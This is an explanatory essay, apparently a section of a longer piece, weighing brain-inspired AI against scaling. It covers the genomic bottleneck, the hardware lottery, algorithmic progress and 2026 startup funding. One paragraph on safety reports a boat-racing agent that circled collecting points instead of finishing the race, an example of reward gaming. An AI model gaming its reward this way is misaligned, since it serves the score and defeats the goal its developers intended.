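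The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so a person can inherit only rules for growing a brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. Listing where each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses goes would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 450 terabytes, which is 600,000 times as much. The worm *C. elegans* could inherit its exact wiring, because a list of its roughly 7,000 connections would take about 7 kilobytes and its genome can hold 25 megabytes.

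The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so critics can argue that the brain's wiring is a compromise. Zador argued in 2019 that this "genomic bottleneck" is useful because short rules have to capture what is generally important. Zador and colleagues compare starting a network with random weights to building an organism from a random genome. They propose searching for compact developmental rules that give networks a better starting point.

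There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues trained ordinary networks whose weights were generated by a much smaller "genomic" network. They compressed several standard designs by a factor of hundreds or more. Without any further training, some of the resulting networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones. On the harder problems, the compressed networks also learned new tasks better.

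But animals need a short genetic description of their brains partly because parents can't copy their synapses into their children. Developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly, and they usually teach new skills starting from those weights instead of random ones. Compact rules would have to give a better start than an existing model does, and nobody has shown at a large scale that they do.

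### Nobody knows which features matter

An engineer who wants to copy the brain also has to decide what to copy. A 2023 atlas sorted the cells of the human brain into more than 3,000 groups by the genes they use. Some of the differences between these groups are probably essential to thought, and others may only keep the cells alive.

Even complete data might not settle the question. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple chip from the 1970s that they already understood. They had data on all 3,510 transistors while it ran three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*. These transistors carried out small general operations that this game happened to need, but a careless researcher might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also failed to show how the chip works.

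Engineers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can add a feature to a machine and measure the result. But features may work only in combination. Masse's gating, for example, preserved old skills far better with stabilisation than without it. Testing 20 candidate features takes 20 tests individually, 190 in pairs and about a million in every possible combination. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence against a feature, although its supporters can't indefinitely attribute failures to the absence of other features.

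### The hardware lottery

Some brain-inspired designs may have lost out because they did not suit the available chips. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better.

Deep learning itself had to wait for suitable hardware. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips. Hooker gives Hinton's capsules as a possible example of an idea held back by hardware, since their operations ran badly on the chips that made convolutional networks fast. Zador and colleagues similarly complain that graphics chips are good at doing the same calculation on a full grid of numbers but poorly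 suited to sparse, recurrent or unsynchronised activity.

The transformer also benefited from suiting the available hardware. An older recurrent network has to read a text one token after another, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips well.

Hardware can explain why a method is slow or expensive, but it explains low accuracy in a trained network less well. The hardware lottery is therefore a reasonable explanation for predictive coding's 18 days of training on ImageNet, but not for accuracy that fell as layers were added. Slow methods do get less tuning, because each experiment takes longer, so hardware can also explain part of an accuracy gap. The lottery has little bearing on the tests of HRM's separate fast and slow modules, because the models compared ran on the same sort of chip and consisted of much the same transformer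 layers.

### Better algorithms or more computation?

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, presents evidence against the simplified version of the bitter lesson that some people hold, in which larger training runs explain nearly all progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates put the training computation for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If those estimates are right, training computation rose at most about fivefold between GPT-4 and those Claude models, while capabilities improved enormously.

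Ideas evidently matter, but most of the known improvements came from sources other than biology, such as better data and training on tasks with checkable answers. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT studied why algorithms became so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attributed most of the gain they could account for to replacing recurrent networks with transformers. The biggest step therefore moved away from recurrence, a brain-like feature. It also saved more computation at larger scales, as Sutton would have expected.

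Computation also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory with a promising idea from neuroscience needs a lot of computation to test whether the idea keeps working as models grow.

### Taking principles and leaving details

Many researchers hold a position between copying brains and ignoring them. Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick set it out in "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" (2017). They wanted to borrow from the upper two of Marr's three levels, which describe the problem a system solves and the steps it uses to solve it. They were much less interested in exactly how neurons carry out those steps, and treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement.

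They also proposed using neuroscience to validate methods that engineers already have. If the brain uses something like temporal-difference learning, the method is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and a laboratory has more reason to persist with it through early failures. This argument is sensible if the match is specific, as it was with dopamine. It is much weaker for attention, which brains could implement but aren't known to use.

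Hassabis's recent views are compatible with this position but give little indication of where new ideas should come from. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and that there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. If so, brains are a good source of ideas for building household robots, but less useful for predicting how proteins fold.

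Marblestone also raises a safety objection, that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". A model trained on human text picks up roughly normal human values, whereas one that learns entirely from its own rewards may pursue those rewards in ways nobody wanted. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The concern applies mainly to learning from reward alone and much less to something like a brain-like memory system.

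The weakness of the middle position is that it doesn't identify the principles in advance. Before 2012, a sceptic could easily have dismissed the layout of the visual cortex as a detail. In practice, the position means trying simplified versions of biological features and keeping those that help. This is a good way to do research, but it does little to predict which features will help.

### Who is paying for alternatives in 2026

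Investors put several billion dollars into alternatives to today's language models, but only a small part of that money went to companies that study the brain. The table is based mainly on Transformer's reporting.

| Company | Money raised | Main bet | What it takes from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | $500 million | The brain's "core algorithm" | Mechanisms, if it can find them |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learning from far less data | Mainly a target, plus some inspiration |
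| AMI Labs | Over $1 billion | JEPA, which predicts abstract summaries | General principles |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion | Reinforcement learning without human data | Trial and error |
| World Labs | $1 billion | Models that simulate the physical world | Very little |
| Unreasonable Labs | $13.5 million | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | Ideas about concepts from cognitive science |

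Flourish is the clearest case of brain-inspired AI. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, a summary of a Wired article, Bezos backs the company, which is reportedly worth $2.5 billion. It wants neuroscientists and AI researchers to work together on systems that learn continuously and use a tiny fraction of today's computing power. The company calls its goal the brain's "core algorithm", which assumes that the brain has only one. Mountcastle believed this of the neocortex, but the varied anatomy of the cortex makes it uncertain.

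Despite its name, Flapping Airplanes doesn't intend to copy nature closely. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes its philosophy as brain-inspired but not brain-constrained. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company may replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that backpropagation makes possible. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, a comparison that leaves out both evolution and how much more the models know. *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, from its investor Sequoia Capital, describes models inspired by "the data efficiency of biology". Data efficiency is an ability, not a mechanism, so the company could succeed with a method that no brain uses. The Decoder also reports that Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher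 Jerry Tworek, was seeking up to $1 billion for new designs that need much less data.

Flourish and Flapping Airplanes have raised $680 million together. Zador and colleagues estimate that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in transformers, so the two companies' funding is well under 1% of one year's total. This supports the complaint that the field has explored few alternatives to transformers. But large companies are looking for new designs too. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures.

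New companies also have to compete with models that keep improving. Unreasonable Labs said that when an engineer asked its system for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, the system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem.
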